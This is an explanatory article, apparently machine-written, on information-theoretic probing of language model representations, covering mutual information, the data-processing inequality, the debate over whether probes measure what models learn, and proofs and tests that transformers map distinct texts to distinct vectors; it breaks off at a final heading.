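# Information-theoretic probing: can a strong enough probe recover any solvable task from a language model's representations?

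## Probes, representations and information

A probe is a classifier that predicts some property of a text, such as a word's part of speech, from the vectors a language model computes while processing the text. Researchers train only the probe, not the language model. If the probe does well on new text, they usually conclude that the model has learned something about the property without being trained to. Information-theoretic probing measures, in bits, how much the vectors reduce uncertainty about the property. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argued in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that the vectors hold exactly as much information about the property as the sentence itself. If so, a powerful enough probe with enough data could succeed regardless of what the model had learned.

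### Contextual representations

A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it computes a vector, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers, and revises it layer by layer. Older systems such as fastText give every occurrence of a word the same vector. Researchers did most of the early probing work on ELMo and BERT, two models from 2018. These models compute a different vector for each occurrence, called a contextual representation because it depends on the surrounding text.

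Pimentel and colleagues illustrate the difference between fixed and contextual vectors with the word "love". It is a noun in both "love is blind" and "greed can blind love", but it is the subject of the first sentence and the direct object in the second. A fixed vector for "love" is identical in both sentences, so nothing computed from that vector alone can distinguish subject from object. A probe can distinguish them from a contextual vector if the model has encoded enough about the neighbouring words in it. Researchers usually give the probe only one vector, or a pair, so that anything it gets right about the context must come from those vectors.

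Below, S is the sentence, R is the contextual representation of one word in it, and T is the label that the probe must predict. The sentence and the word's position determine R, since a frozen model always computes the same vector from the same input.

### The probe

The simplest probes are linear. For a vector r, a linear probe assigns each label t the probability

q(t | r) = softmax(Wr + b),

where the matrix W has one row per label, the vector b adds a constant to each label's score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. Training adjusts W and b until the correct labels get high probability. A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, puts one or more layers of nonlinear units between the vector and the scores, and can therefore fit rules that no linear probe can. The set of classifiers among which training chooses, for instance all linear ones, is the probe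 family. The labels come from text that people have annotated by hand. For their part-of-speech probes, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, used the Penn Treebank, a standard annotated corpus of English, with 39,832 training sentences and 45 possible tags.

Linear probes go back to *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), in which Alain and Bengio attached them to every layer of image classifiers and likened them to thermometers because they took readings without disturbing the network. Linguistic probing began slightly earlier. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces it to two 2015 studies that trained classifiers on static word embeddings.

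### The stock tasks

Two tasks dominate the early literature. In part-of-speech labelling, the probe receives the vector of a single word and predicts its category, such as noun, verb or adjective. It labels each word separately, whereas a full tagger models the whole sequence of tags in a sentence.

The other task, dependency arc labelling, is based on dependency grammar, in which every word in a sentence except one depends on another word, its head. Each link between a word and its head, called an arc, is labelled with a grammatical relation. In "greed can blind love", both "greed" and "love" depend on the verb "blind", the first as its subject and the second as its direct object. The probe receives the vectors of the two words joined by an arc, which the annotation supplies, and predicts the relation.

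Full dependency parsing requires finding the head of every word and recovering the whole tree, which depends on the entire sentence. Hewitt and Liang used a task of intermediate difficulty, dependency edge prediction, in which the probe picks each word's head independently and the choices need not form a tree.

A probe's accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the task is. *Pareto Probing* (Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues, 2020) tested a dictionary lookup built from the training labels, with no language model involved. In English it reached 86% accuracy on part-of-speech labelling and 68% on arc labelling. Lookup works well for part-of-speech labelling because most words are usually the same part of speech, so a probe accuracy of 90% on that task is much less impressive than it sounds.

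### The usual inference, and the doubt about it

Hewitt and Liang's linear probe on the first layer of ELMo reached 97.2% accuracy on part-of-speech labelling. ELMo was trained to predict words from their neighbours, without any part-of-speech tags, and the probe is only a matrix and a softmax. It seems to follow that the vectors already contained the grammatical categories, and that ELMo in some sense "knows" them.

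Researchers have not agreed on what good probe performance shows. Belinkov found that they variously took it to mean that the representations are of high quality, that the information in them is readable, or that it is extractable, often without defining these terms. Some researchers also took it as evidence of how the model performs its own task. That claim needs separate evidence, because a representation can contain information that later layers never use.

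Hewitt and Liang raised a more basic doubt about the probe, asking whether the representation encodes linguistic structure or the probe has "just learned the task". A probe trained on almost forty thousand tagged sentences could learn a good deal of English grammar from them. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives a simple example of the problem. If the probe can identify the word "walk" from its vector, it can memorize that "walk" is a verb, and do the same for every other word in the training set. It would then score well on those words without using anything the model had learned about syntax.

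Probes can also score well on networks that have not been trained. Alain and Bengio placed probes throughout an image classifier for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, while all its weights were still random. The probes' test error fell from 8% to 2% across the random layers. Belinkov reports that studies of language models found similar effects, with probes decoding a significant amount from random features. Raw accuracy alone is therefore not enough to tell whether a high score comes from a well-trained model, a probe that did the learning, or an input that was already easy to classify.

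The doubt persists in recent work. The study of African languages compares its probes with control probes trained on random labels, a check that Hewitt and Liang introduced. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does the same for probes of the vectors that Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B compute during step-by-step reasoning. Other recent work uses probes as detectors. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that flag requests for help with cyberattacks, and it informed Google DeepMind's deployment of such probes in its public Gemini models. Gemini computes the vectors anyway, so only the probe adds computation, and the best probes performed comparably to a prompted language model at less than a ten-thousandth of the price. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) tests probes that flag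 likely hallucinations before the model has produced a word. It finds a narrower use for them, because the model's confidence in its own output detected errors about as well or better in all but the smallest models.

It hardly matters whether the probe or the language model learned the task when the probe is used as a detector, as long as it detects accurately. But the distinction matters a great deal for claims about what the model has learned. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) therefore take high probe accuracy to show only that a property is decodable from the vectors.

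### Measuring information

"Decodable" and "encoded" are loose words. Information theory offers exact ones, and the argument over probing uses six of them.

Entropy measures how uncertain the label is before anyone looks at the representation. If a label has probability p, learning that it has occurred yields log₂(1/p) bits: one bit for a label with probability 1/2, two bits for a label with probability 1/4. Entropy is the average over all labels:

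H(T) = −Σ p(t) log₂ p(t).

Suppose that a word is a noun with probability 1/2, a verb with probability 1/4 and an adjective with probability 1/4. The entropy is then 1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 2 + 1/4 × 2 = 1.5 bits.

Conditional entropy is the uncertainty that remains, on average, once R is known:

H(T | R) = Σ p(r) H(T | R = r).

If R is a cue that reveals only whether the word is a noun, no uncertainty remains in the half of cases where it is one. In the other half, the word is equally likely to be a verb or an adjective, which leaves one bit. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.5 bits.

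Mutual information is the difference between the two:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R).

In the example, the mutual information is 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 bit, so the cue provides one of the 1.5 bits needed to determine the part of speech. The definition doesn't restrict how the label is computed from R, so the mutual information is as high when the label follows from the vector by a very complicated rule as when it is written in the first coordinate.

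The formulas so far use the true probabilities, which nobody has. What a researcher has is a probe, with its own estimates q(t | r). The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far such an estimate is from the truth:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(t) log₂ [p(t) / q(t)].

It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. Cross-entropy is the average number of bits by which the true label surprises the probe, that is, the average of −log₂ q(t | r) over real examples. It is also the quantity that training normally minimises. Multiplying and dividing by q inside the logarithm of the conditional entropy, and rearranging, gives

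H_q(T | R) = H(T | R) + average KL(p(· | r) ‖ q(· | r)).

A probe's cross-entropy is thus the uncertainty that remains in the label given the representation, plus a penalty for the probe's errors. This penalty is never negative, so H(T) − H_q(T | R) is at most the mutual information, ignoring the sampling error of a finite test set.

For example, a probe might read the noun cue correctly but give each remaining word a probability of 3/4 of being a verb and 1/4 of being an adjective, when the two are equally common. Its cross-entropy on those words is about 1.21 bits instead of 1. Averaged with the nouns, where its cross-entropy is zero, this gives about 0.60 bits, so the estimated information is 1.5 − 0.60 = 0.90 bits. The cue carries one bit, so the penalty makes the estimate about a tenth too low.

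### The data-processing inequality

The last of the six concerns what happens to information along a chain of computation. If R is computed from S, and depends on T only by way of S, then

I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S).

Processing can lose information about the label T but cannot add any, so any function c applied to the representation R satisfies I(T; c(R)) ≤ I(T; R). Suppose the full sentence in the example determines the part of speech, and so carries all 1.5 bits. A program that reduces the sentence to "noun" or "not a noun" keeps one bit, and no further processing of its output can recover the remaining half a bit.

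Each layer of an image classifier works only on the output of earlier ones, so by the inequality, later layers cannot hold more information about what is in the picture than the picture does. Yet probes do better on the later layers, a puzzle that Alain and Bengio noticed at the start. In ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, a linear probe was wrong 99% of the time on the input pixels and 31% of the time on the last block of layers, and the error fell at almost every step in between.

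Both facts can be true because the inequality concerns the information available to a probe of any power, while a linear probe measures how much a very weak one can extract. Alain and Bengio illustrated this by comparing a photograph of a lion with the hexadecimal code that encodes it. The code contains all the information in the photograph, but a person would need the photograph to recognize the lion. They concluded that neural networks should be credited with producing computationally useful representations rather than with information content in the technical sense.

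The inequality implies that a language model's contextual representation cannot contain more information about a word's part of speech than the sentence from which the model computed it. It sets no lower limit, so it would hold whether the model discarded half of that information or none of it.

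## The argument that an unrestricted probe can recover any solvable task

The data-processing inequality limits a contextual representation to the information in the sentence. Pimentel and colleagues turned this upper limit into an equality by assuming that a language model never gives two sentences the same representation. Two more premises, about the size of the probe and the amount of training data, lead from the equality to the claim that a trained probe can succeed at any task the sentence makes solvable. The whole argument has five steps:

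1. The sentence determines the label, up to whatever ambiguity the sentence leaves.
2. The language model gives different sentences different representations.
3. In principle, therefore, one could work out the sentence from the representation, and so I(T; S) = I(T; R).
4. A large enough neural network can approximate the function from R to T.
5. There is enough labelled data for training to find that function.

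Pimentel and colleagues prove step 3. They assume step 1, mention step 4 briefly, and doubt that step 5 holds in practice. Hewitt and Liang had already remarked in 2019 that an expressive enough probe with enough data could learn any task from a representation that loses no information.

*Excess Separability* (2026), which uses probes to detect benchmark contamination, the leaking of test questions into a model's training data, cites the 2020 result as a reason to distrust accuracy without a baseline. Its probes separate two sets of test items. If the sets also differ in wording, the text alone is enough to tell them apart. The paper therefore requires a comparison with the strongest classifier that can be built from those surface differences.

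### Solvable tasks and the ceiling on accuracy

A task is solvable, in the sense of the first premise, if someone who can see the whole sentence could predict the label. Part-of-speech labelling is solvable. So is predicting whether the sentence has an odd number of letters, which has no linguistic interest but is fully determined by the text. Predicting the weekday on which the author wrote the sentence is mostly not solvable, because few sentences contain any clue.

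Some labels stay uncertain even when the whole sentence is known. In "I saw her duck", the word "duck" may be a noun or a verb. Suppose it is a noun in three quarters of the uses of this sentence. The remaining uncertainty is 3/4 × log₂(4/3) + 1/4 × log₂ 4, or about 0.81 bits, and the best possible guess, "noun", is right 75% of the time. Averaged over all sentences, this uncertainty is H(T | S). If one word in ten were as ambiguous as "duck" and the rest were unambiguous, H(T | S) would be about 0.08 bits and the highest possible accuracy would be 97.5%.

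So even a perfect probe has a cross-entropy of H(T | S), not zero, and its accuracy falls short of 100% wherever the text is ambiguous. Inconsistent annotation has the same effect, because when two annotators label the same sentence differently, a probe cannot infer from the sentence which of them produced a given label. A bigger probe or a better language model does not help, because the missing information is not in the text.

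### Why the representation holds as much information as the sentence

The second premise, which concerns language models, is that every contextual representation is unique. Pimentel and colleagues assume that two vectors differ whenever they come from different sentences or from different positions in the same sentence. They argue that a finite vocabulary allows only countably many sentences, as many as there are whole numbers, while there are uncountably many vectors of real numbers. Even if someone drew every vector at random from a Gaussian distribution, the probability of drawing the same one twice would be zero. They ignore the limited precision with which computers store numbers.

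Counting shows that every sentence could have its own vector, but not that a given model assigns one to each. fastText's vectors lie in the same kind of space, yet fastText gives "love" the same vector in every sentence. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) later offered a proof that decoder-only transformers, the architecture of most current language models, do give different inputs different vectors.

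The equality in step 3 follows from the second premise by applying the data-processing inequality twice. Different words in one sentence have different labels, so let S be the sentence with the word in question marked. Let f be the function that the frozen model computes, so that R = f(S). Since R depends on the label only by way of S, the inequality gives

I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S).

By the second premise f is injective, meaning that no two marked sentences lead to the same vector. Each vector that f produces therefore comes from exactly one marked sentence, and some function g maps it back, so that g(R) = S. In principle one could construct g by running the model on every possible sentence and listing the results. Since g has only R to work with, its output can't hold more information about the label than R does:

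I(T; g(R)) ≤ I(T; R).

But g(R) is S, so the left-hand side is I(T; S). The representation thus holds at most as much information about the label as the sentence, and also at least as much, which leaves only

I(T; R) = I(T; S).

Pimentel and colleagues state the theorem for all the vectors of a sentence taken together. They then point out that, by the same reasoning, some function maps a single word's vector back to its sentence. This case applies to a probe that receives only one vector.

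The proof requires only that g exists. Computing g might take longer than the age of the universe, and training might never find it. The proof also doesn't use the first premise, which just guarantees that there is information about the label to recover. If the label were a coin toss unrelated to the text, the sentence and the representation would both contain zero bits about it, and the equality would still be true.

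### The same result for an untrained network

The first three steps do not assume that the language model has been trained. Even if its weights are random, the sentences still determine the labels, because that relationship depends only on language and annotation. The proof therefore still holds if the random network gives every sentence its own vector. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* finds that decoder-only transformers meet this condition at random initialisation with probability one, and that training preserves it.

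A trained model and an untrained copy of it therefore hold the same amount of information about a word's part of speech, a sentence's sentiment, or anything else that follows from the text. So mutual information can't measure what the model has learned. This also makes the success of probes on random features less surprising, since those features contain the information, but it doesn't explain why a probe of limited size can extract it.

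### Eight sentences and eight random numbers

A small example shows what the theorem leaves out. Suppose there are eight equally likely sentences containing the word "love", which is the subject in four and the object in the other four. A random-number generator assigns each sentence a number, which serves as its entire representation.

| Sentence | Representation | Label of "love" |
|---|---|---|
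| love is blind | 0.62 | subject |
| greed can blind love | 0.17 | object |
| love conquers all | 0.08 | subject |
| poets praise love | 0.91 | object |
| love fades | 0.35 | subject |
| they found love | 0.54 | object |
| love hurts | 0.88 | subject |
| nobody buys love | 0.29 | object |

The two labels are equally common, so H(T) is 1 bit. Each number belongs to one sentence, and each sentence has one label, so the number determines the label and H(T | R) is zero. The mutual information is 1 − 0 = 1 bit, the most that any representation, including BERT's vectors, could hold about this label.

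A probe can extract that bit only by storing the table. Sorted by size, the numbers have the labels subject, object, object, subject, object, subject, subject, object. A rule that cuts the line between 0 and 1 in five places reproduces this sequence, but it is the table in another form. The rule would grow with the number of sentences. For a million sentences split evenly between the two labels, about half of all neighbouring pairs of numbers would have different labels, so the rule would need about 500,000 cuts.

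If we train the probe on six of the sentences and hold out two, one with each label, the six known pairs give no information about the other two labels, because the generator produced the held-out numbers without regard to grammar. Although the representations contain all the information about the held-out sentences, every rule gets exactly half of their labels right, averaged over random draws of the numbers. Its average cross-entropy on them is at least one bit, and it reaches one bit only by giving both labels a probability of 1/2.

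Suppose instead that the numbers for subject sentences all lie just above 0 and those for object sentences just below 1, with a different number for each sentence. The mutual information is still 1 bit, but a single threshold in the middle separates the labels. One example of each label is enough to place the threshold, and it will correctly classify new sentences represented in the same way. Most people who call one of these two representations better are referring to this difference, which mutual information does not measure.

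The example also shows why the second premise matters. If the generator had given "love fades" and "they found love" the same number, a reader of that number could not tell whether "love" was the subject or the object. One bit of uncertainty would remain in two of the eight cases, and the mutual information would drop to 0.75 bits. If "love fades" and "love hurts" had shared a number, no information about the label would have been lost, because they have the same label. Distinct representations are therefore sufficient for the equality but not necessary, since a model can merge sentences as long as the uncertainty about the label stays the same.

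### Expressing the rule and finding it

The last two premises bridge the gap between information that is present and a probe that succeeds. To see where they come in, it helps to write H(T) − I(T; R) for H(T | R) in the earlier formula for a probe's cross-entropy, a form that *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) credits to Zhu and Rudzicz (2020):

H_q(T | R) = H(T) − I(T; R) + average KL(p(· | r) ‖ q(· | r)).

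The entropy of the labels doesn't depend on the representation, and the mutual information is the same for all injective representations of the same text. So if a probe on one such representation has a lower cross-entropy than a probe on another, the difference comes entirely from the last term, the probe's error, and not from a difference in information about the labels. This applies when comparing BERT with an untrained copy of BERT, or two layers of the same model, as long as neither gives different sentences the same representation.

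The fourth premise rules out large errors that arise because the probe family contains no good rule. Pimentel and colleagues support it with George Cybenko's 1989 theorem, which they cite as showing that a multilayer perceptron with a single hidden layer can represent any function on the unit cube, though it may need a very large number of hidden units. Strictly, the theorem concerns continuous functions, which the network can approximate as closely as one likes. This hardly restricts probing, because a model with a finite vocabulary and a limit on input length can produce only finitely many vectors, and a continuous function can match any values assigned to finitely many distinct points. The table of random numbers also satisfies the fourth premise, since a network with enough units can reproduce its five cuts.

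But the theorem guarantees only that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them or that a rule that fits the training sentences will work on others. Those require the fifth premise, which is the weakest part of the argument. For the random numbers, having enough data means training on every sentence the probe will ever be used on. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁴⁰ strings of ten words. Most are nonsense, but the sensible ones still vastly outnumber the roughly forty thousand training sentences in the Penn Treebank.

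Pimentel and colleagues encountered a version of this problem in their own experiments. Besides BERT's vectors, they gave probes two kinds of fixed word vectors, one from fastText and one random. Both kinds only identify the word, so they hold the same information about its part of speech. Yet in English, probes reached 83% accuracy with random vectors, 90% with fastText and 95% with BERT. In Korean the figures were 70%, 85% and 92%. Pimentel and colleagues explain that a probe on random vectors can only guess when a word was missing from its training data. A fastText vector for such a word resembles those of similar words, so the probe can use what it learned from them. In a language whose vocabulary has no fixed limit, learning the rule for random vectors would take an infinite dataset.

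Two of the six authors later made this a criticism of the original analysis. Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, observe that the argument is only of practical use if a probe trained on finite data matches the true distribution of the labels. They replace mutual information with the amount that a probe has managed to extract after N examples:

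cross-entropy of a guess from label frequencies − cross-entropy of the probe,

where both the guess and the probe have learned from the same N examples. They prove that this quantity approaches I(T; R) as N grows without limit, provided that the probe family contains the true distribution and some technical conditions hold. These requirements correspond closely to the fourth and fifth premises. If the family lacks the true distribution, the quantity approaches only what the best probe in the family can extract.

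They then measured how fast it grows with more data by training probes for English, Basque, Marathi and Turkish on 50 different amounts of data, from a single example to the whole annotated corpus. On English part-of-speech labelling, the curve for random word vectors rose far more slowly than the curve for fastText but ended up near it, as one would expect of two representations with the same information. More surprisingly, on dependency arc labelling with very few examples, probes on BERT and two of its successors, RoBERTa and ALBERT, did worse than a guess from label frequencies. Their vectors have so many coordinates that the probes overfitted the few examples. A representation can thus hold nearly everything about a label and still make a probe's predictions worse when there are few training examples.

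The five-step argument is valid, and these curves don't refute it, but they show that "enough data" can mean very different amounts. For a real model, the fifth premise can be nearly true for one task and far from true for another, and finding out which requires training probes.

### What a perfect probe would reveal

Pimentel and colleagues concluded from their theorem that, if probing means estimating mutual information, it is "nonsensical" to look for syntax in contextual representations. The vectors contain as much information about syntax as the sentence does, so the answer is known before the experiment begins.

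They also asked what a perfect probe, one with no error at all, would measure. Researchers often compare a contextual representation with the word alone, W, to find out how much the context contributes. With perfect probes, the difference would be

I(T; R) − I(T; W) = I(T; S) − I(T; W) = I(T; S | W).

The formula no longer contains the representation. It now measures how much information the sentence gives about the label beyond what the word gives. For part-of-speech labelling, this measures how ambiguous words are in a given language, and it would be the same for BERT, a newer model or a random-number generator. In the eight sentences above, the word is always "love", so W holds no information about the label, and the difference is 1 bit for any representation that keeps the sentences distinct. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that perfect probes provide insights about language and not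 about the representations.

That number might be useful to a linguist, but it would not be useful to someone who wants to know whether BERT has learned grammar. The better the probe, the less its result depends on BERT. The paper still advises researchers to use the best-performing probe they can find because it defines the goal as estimating mutual information, a definition that readers can reject even if they accept the theorem.

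### The objection from ease of extraction

The main objection is that researchers who probe a model rarely want to know whether an unrestricted probe could recover parts of speech from its vectors. They want to know whether the model has already done part of the computation needed to recover them. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) note in *Conditional probing* that a representation that assigns each sentence a unique integer has the same mutual information with any property as BERT's representation of the sentence, yet BERT's is more useful. They also compare an encrypted document with its plain text. Both hold the same information about the document's topic, but only because mutual information ignores how much computation decryption takes. They take the theorem to show that estimating mutual information is not the goal of probing, whereas Pimentel and colleagues had inferred from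 it that probing made little sense.

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, treat high mutual information with the label as necessary for any probe to do well, but they also require a good representation to allow a simple rule for predicting the label. The random numbers above have high mutual information with the label but allow no such rule.

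Pimentel and colleagues had largely accepted this objection in advance. They acknowledged that BERT may make the syntactic information in a string of words easier to extract, and that better representations should make probes easier to learn. But they complained that nobody had properly defined ease of extraction, with the possible exception of Xu and colleagues, who published a theory of usable information in 2020. Counting the probe's layers would not work as a definition, because a single hidden layer can represent any function if it is wide enough. They urged the field to work on a definition but did not attempt one.

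The two camps therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Both accept the theorem, and both think that future work should measure how easily a probe can extract a property. The 2020 paper was important more for showing that how much information a representation contains is the wrong question for most of the purposes researchers had in mind than for its verdict on probing.

Ease of extraction is hard to define because it depends on the reader. The encrypted document is unreadable to most people but clear to someone with the key. Researchers can specify the reader by restricting the probe to linear rules or by limiting its training data. Pimentel and Cotterell prefer to limit the data, and regard a restriction to linear rules as arbitrary. The two limits may rank representations differently. For example, the vectors that most help linear probes trained on a full corpus might hurt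 probes trained on ten examples.

Pimentel and colleagues saw one good reason to use simple probes, which they credit to Saphra and Lopez (2019). A simple probe may reveal whether information has a structure that other systems using the representation could exploit. In a language model, the later layers are such a system. Each layer can apply only limited computation to the vectors it receives, so it probably can't use information that only a very large lookup table could extract.

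### Contained, accessible and used

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from treating three claims about a representation as one.

A representation R *contains* a property T if their mutual information, I(T; R), is greater than zero. For an injective model, this is true of every property that the sentence gives any information about, and the proof does not need probing experiments. It is also true for the random numbers and for untrained transformers.

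A representation makes T *accessible* if a specific limited reader can predict T from it. The limit may be on the complexity of the reader's rule, the number of examples or the amount of computation, and the claim is not definite unless it specifies which. Unlike the first claim, this one can be true of a trained model and false of its untrained copy, so it can reflect what training achieved. Ordinary probing experiments test this claim, even when their papers describe it differently. If the probe succeeds, the reader was strong enough to predict T, but a failure shows only that this reader was too weak or had too little data. *Excess Separability* explains that a negative result from a linear probe means that the property is not *linearly* decodable at the chosen point.

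The model *uses* T if its output depends on the information about T in the representation. Neither of the other claims implies this. Belinkov points out that the model's own task plays no part in the experiment once researchers have computed the vectors. In a study he describes, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained models on data where every example had the same value of some linguistic property, which made the property useless for the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the models' representations.

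A model can also use information that a linear probe, the most common kind, partly or wholly misses. Suppose two coordinates of a vector are each either 0 or 1, and the label is "singular" if they are equal and "plural" if they differ. No linear probe can get more than three of the four combinations right. A later layer with a few nonlinear units could compute the label exactly, and the model could use it to choose the next verb.

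Evidence that a model uses a property has to come from the model's behaviour. *Probe with Participation Trophies* therefore treats decoding a property as a first stage and intervention as the next. In amnesic probing, for example, researchers remove information about a property from the vectors and measure how the model's predictions change.

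## Whether real models keep all the information in the sentence

The claim that a representation keeps all the information in its sentence assumes that no two sentences share a vector. Pimentel and colleagues supported this assumption by noting that there are countably many sentences and uncountably many vectors, which shows only that there are enough vectors for each sentence to have its own. A function that maps every sentence to the zero vector also maps a countable set into an uncountable one, but it loses all the information in the sentence.

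Their comparison with random Gaussian vectors does not justify the premise that real models keep all the information in the sentence. A language model computes the vectors for all sentences with the same weights instead of drawing each one separately, and some of its operations give the same output for different inputs. Layer normalisation, for example, subtracts the average of a vector's coordinates from each coordinate, so (1, 2, 3) and (11, 12, 13) both become (−1, 0, 1) before rescaling. Whether a whole network gives different sentences the same representation depends on how such operations combine, so the premise needs either a proof for a specific architecture or tests on real models.

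### Why almost no setting of the weights merges two texts

A collision occurs when a model maps two different texts to the same vector. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* proves that collisions at the last token have probability zero in decoder-only transformers, which read text from left to right. The proof examines which settings of the model's weights would make two given texts collide.

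Let θ stand for all the weights, and let r(s; θ) be the final-layer vector at the last token of text s. The squared distance between the vectors of two texts s and s′ is

h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²,

which is zero exactly when they collide. This distance is a real-analytic function of the weights, meaning that near every point it equals a convergent power series. Polynomials and exponentials are real-analytic, and so is anything built from them by adding, multiplying, composing, or dividing by something that is never zero. A transformer consists entirely of such operations, provided that its activation function, the nonlinear function inside each layer, is real-analytic too.

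A real-analytic function of the weights is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which has no volume. For instance, x² − y² is zero only on two crossing lines, which have no area. The ReLU activation function, max(0, x), is not real-analytic, and it is zero on half of the number line.

So it is enough to find one setting of the weights at which the two texts do not collide. If the texts end in different tokens or have different lengths, we can set all the weights inside the layers to zero, so that each layer passes its input on unchanged. The last vector is then the sum of a token embedding and a position embedding, which we can choose to differ between the texts. If the texts have the same length and the same last token, they differ earlier, and a single attention head can carry information from the first point of difference to the last position. In either case h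 is not zero everywhere, so the weights that make these two texts collide have measure zero.

With a finite vocabulary and a maximum length, there are only finitely many texts, and so finitely many pairs of texts. The union of finitely many sets of measure zero also has measure zero. If the initial weights are drawn from a Gaussian or any other distribution with a density, they avoid all of these sets with probability one.

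For a transformer trained with the usual cross-entropy loss and step sizes between 0 and 1, the probability of a collision is still zero after any finite number of gradient descent steps. Each step replaces the weights θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where L is the training loss and η the step size. Take a model with a single weight and the loss θ²/2. A step of size 1 sends every starting value to 0, so if 0 were a colliding weight, every run would end in a collision. A step of size 1/2 halves the weight, so it reaches 0 only from 0. The proof shows that almost every point in the transformer's weight space behaves like the second case. A step can stretch or squeeze a region of possible weights, but it can't flatten a region that has volume into one that has none. The result also covers stochastic gradient descent, which computes the loss on a few examples at a time.

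### What the theorem requires

The theorem holds under six conditions:

- The model is a decoder-only transformer with a finite vocabulary and a maximum text length.
- Its activation function is real-analytic, and its layer normalisation includes a small positive constant that prevents division by zero.
- Its vectors have at least four coordinates, and each layer has at least one attention head.
- Each position in the text has its own learned embedding, as in GPT-2.
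- The initial weights come from a distribution with a density, and training takes finitely many gradient steps of sizes between 0 and 1.
- All numbers are exact real numbers.

Any language model of practical size meets the condition on coordinates and heads. The condition on activation functions is also realistic, since all 18 models the paper surveys, including Llama-3, Gemma-2 and DeepSeek-V3, use real-analytic functions.

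The condition on positions excludes more models. Many newer ones, including Llama, use rotary position embeddings, which affect only the attention weights between tokens. If the input is one token repeated, with no special marker at the start, every position contributes the same vector, and a weighted average of identical vectors is that same vector whatever the attention weights. The model therefore computes the same last vector for any parameter values, whether the token appears once or fifty times. A different token at the start removes this limitation, because the number of repetitions then changes how much attention that first token receives.

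This example fits a result in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025), which extends the analysis to every layer. For each layer, either some pair of texts has the same representation whatever the weights, or almost no setting of the weights gives any two texts the same representation. The analyticity argument doesn't establish which case applies, so ruling out the first requires finding a setting that gives the texts different representations.

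Von Strauss also showed that training preserves injectivity under more general conditions, which he argues cover Adam, a widely used optimiser, in exact arithmetic. His argument does not cover gradient clipping, which caps the size of a step, or low-precision training, both of which are common. He also notes that computers in effect store weights on a finite grid. This grid has measure zero, so a result that holds for all weights outside a set of measure zero could still fail for any particular stored model.

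A collision is also easy to build by hand. If "blind" and "kind" had identical token embeddings, the model would compute identical vectors for "love is blind" and "love is kind". Two identical position embeddings can have a similar effect if the other weights suppress the remaining information about word order. Such weight settings have probability zero under the theorem's conditions.

### Searching for collisions in real models

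Since the theorem can't certify a stored model, tests matter. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* reports a search over 100,000 texts from Wikipedia, two large collections of mostly web text, and Python code. Comparing every text with every other takes about 5 billion comparisons per layer. The test counted two last-token vectors as colliding if they were less than 10⁻⁶ apart, and it found no collisions. The smallest distances were:

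| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories-33M | 0.029 | 1.434 | 2.793 |
| Phi-4-mini-instruct | 0.014 | 1.336 | 9.020 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.274 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 |
| Phi-4 14B (4-bit weights) | 0.010 | 1.025 | 8.759 |
| Llama-3.1-70B (4-bit weights) | 0.005 | 0.465 | 3.975 |

Even the smallest distance is a thousand times the threshold. The closest pairs the researchers inspected were pieces of code that differed only in a few line breaks at the end.

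The distances grow with depth. Von Strauss measured the same kind of growth in Llama-3 and Qwen models and attributed it largely to the vectors getting longer. Relative to the vectors' average length, the distances stayed roughly constant across layers, so their growth doesn't mean that later layers separate texts better. He likewise found no identical vectors in a sample drawn from 100,000 texts, although his models computed with 16-bit numbers.

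A random sample could miss collisions between unusually similar texts. A second search therefore took the ten texts with the closest vectors, appended every token in the vocabulary to each in turn, and compared the results. It compared more than 343 billion pairs for Gemma 3 1B and again found no collision. Another test put 10,000 different Wikipedia passages before the words "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy". The next word is "dog" regardless of the passage, so a model could discard the passage without harming its prediction. But the smallest distance between any two final-layer vectors was 3.494 in Mistral-7B and larger in the other two models tested.

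These results are strong for ordinary text, but they test only a tiny part of what the theorem covers. GPT-2 accepts about 10⁴⁸¹⁴ different texts of its maximum length, 1,024 tokens, so no search can rule out collisions among most of them.

### Recovering the text from the vectors

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* presents SipIt, an algorithm that quickly recovers a text using the vectors at every position of one layer and the model's weights up to that layer.

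The first vector depends only on the first token, so SipIt runs the model on candidate tokens until one produces the observed vector. It then keeps that token and tries candidates for the second position, and so on. For a 20-token text and GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, this takes at most about a million trials. SipIt usually needs far fewer because it uses gradients to decide which tokens to try first. It recovered all 100 test texts exactly from GPT-2 Small, in 28 seconds on average, compared with more than an hour for a random-order search.

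The speed depends on having a vector for each position. With only the last vector, the method can't confirm the tokens one at a time, and there are about 10⁹⁴ possible texts of 20 tokens. The theorem implies that the last vector identifies the right text, but the paper leaves an efficient method for finding it to future work. A typical probe is closer to this harder case, since it receives one or two vectors and has no copy of the model to run.

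The paper concludes that probes do not fail because information is missing. This is fair for a probe that receives the last vector or all of them, but wrong for one that receives only the vector of a word in the middle of a text.

### A word's vector does not depend on what follows

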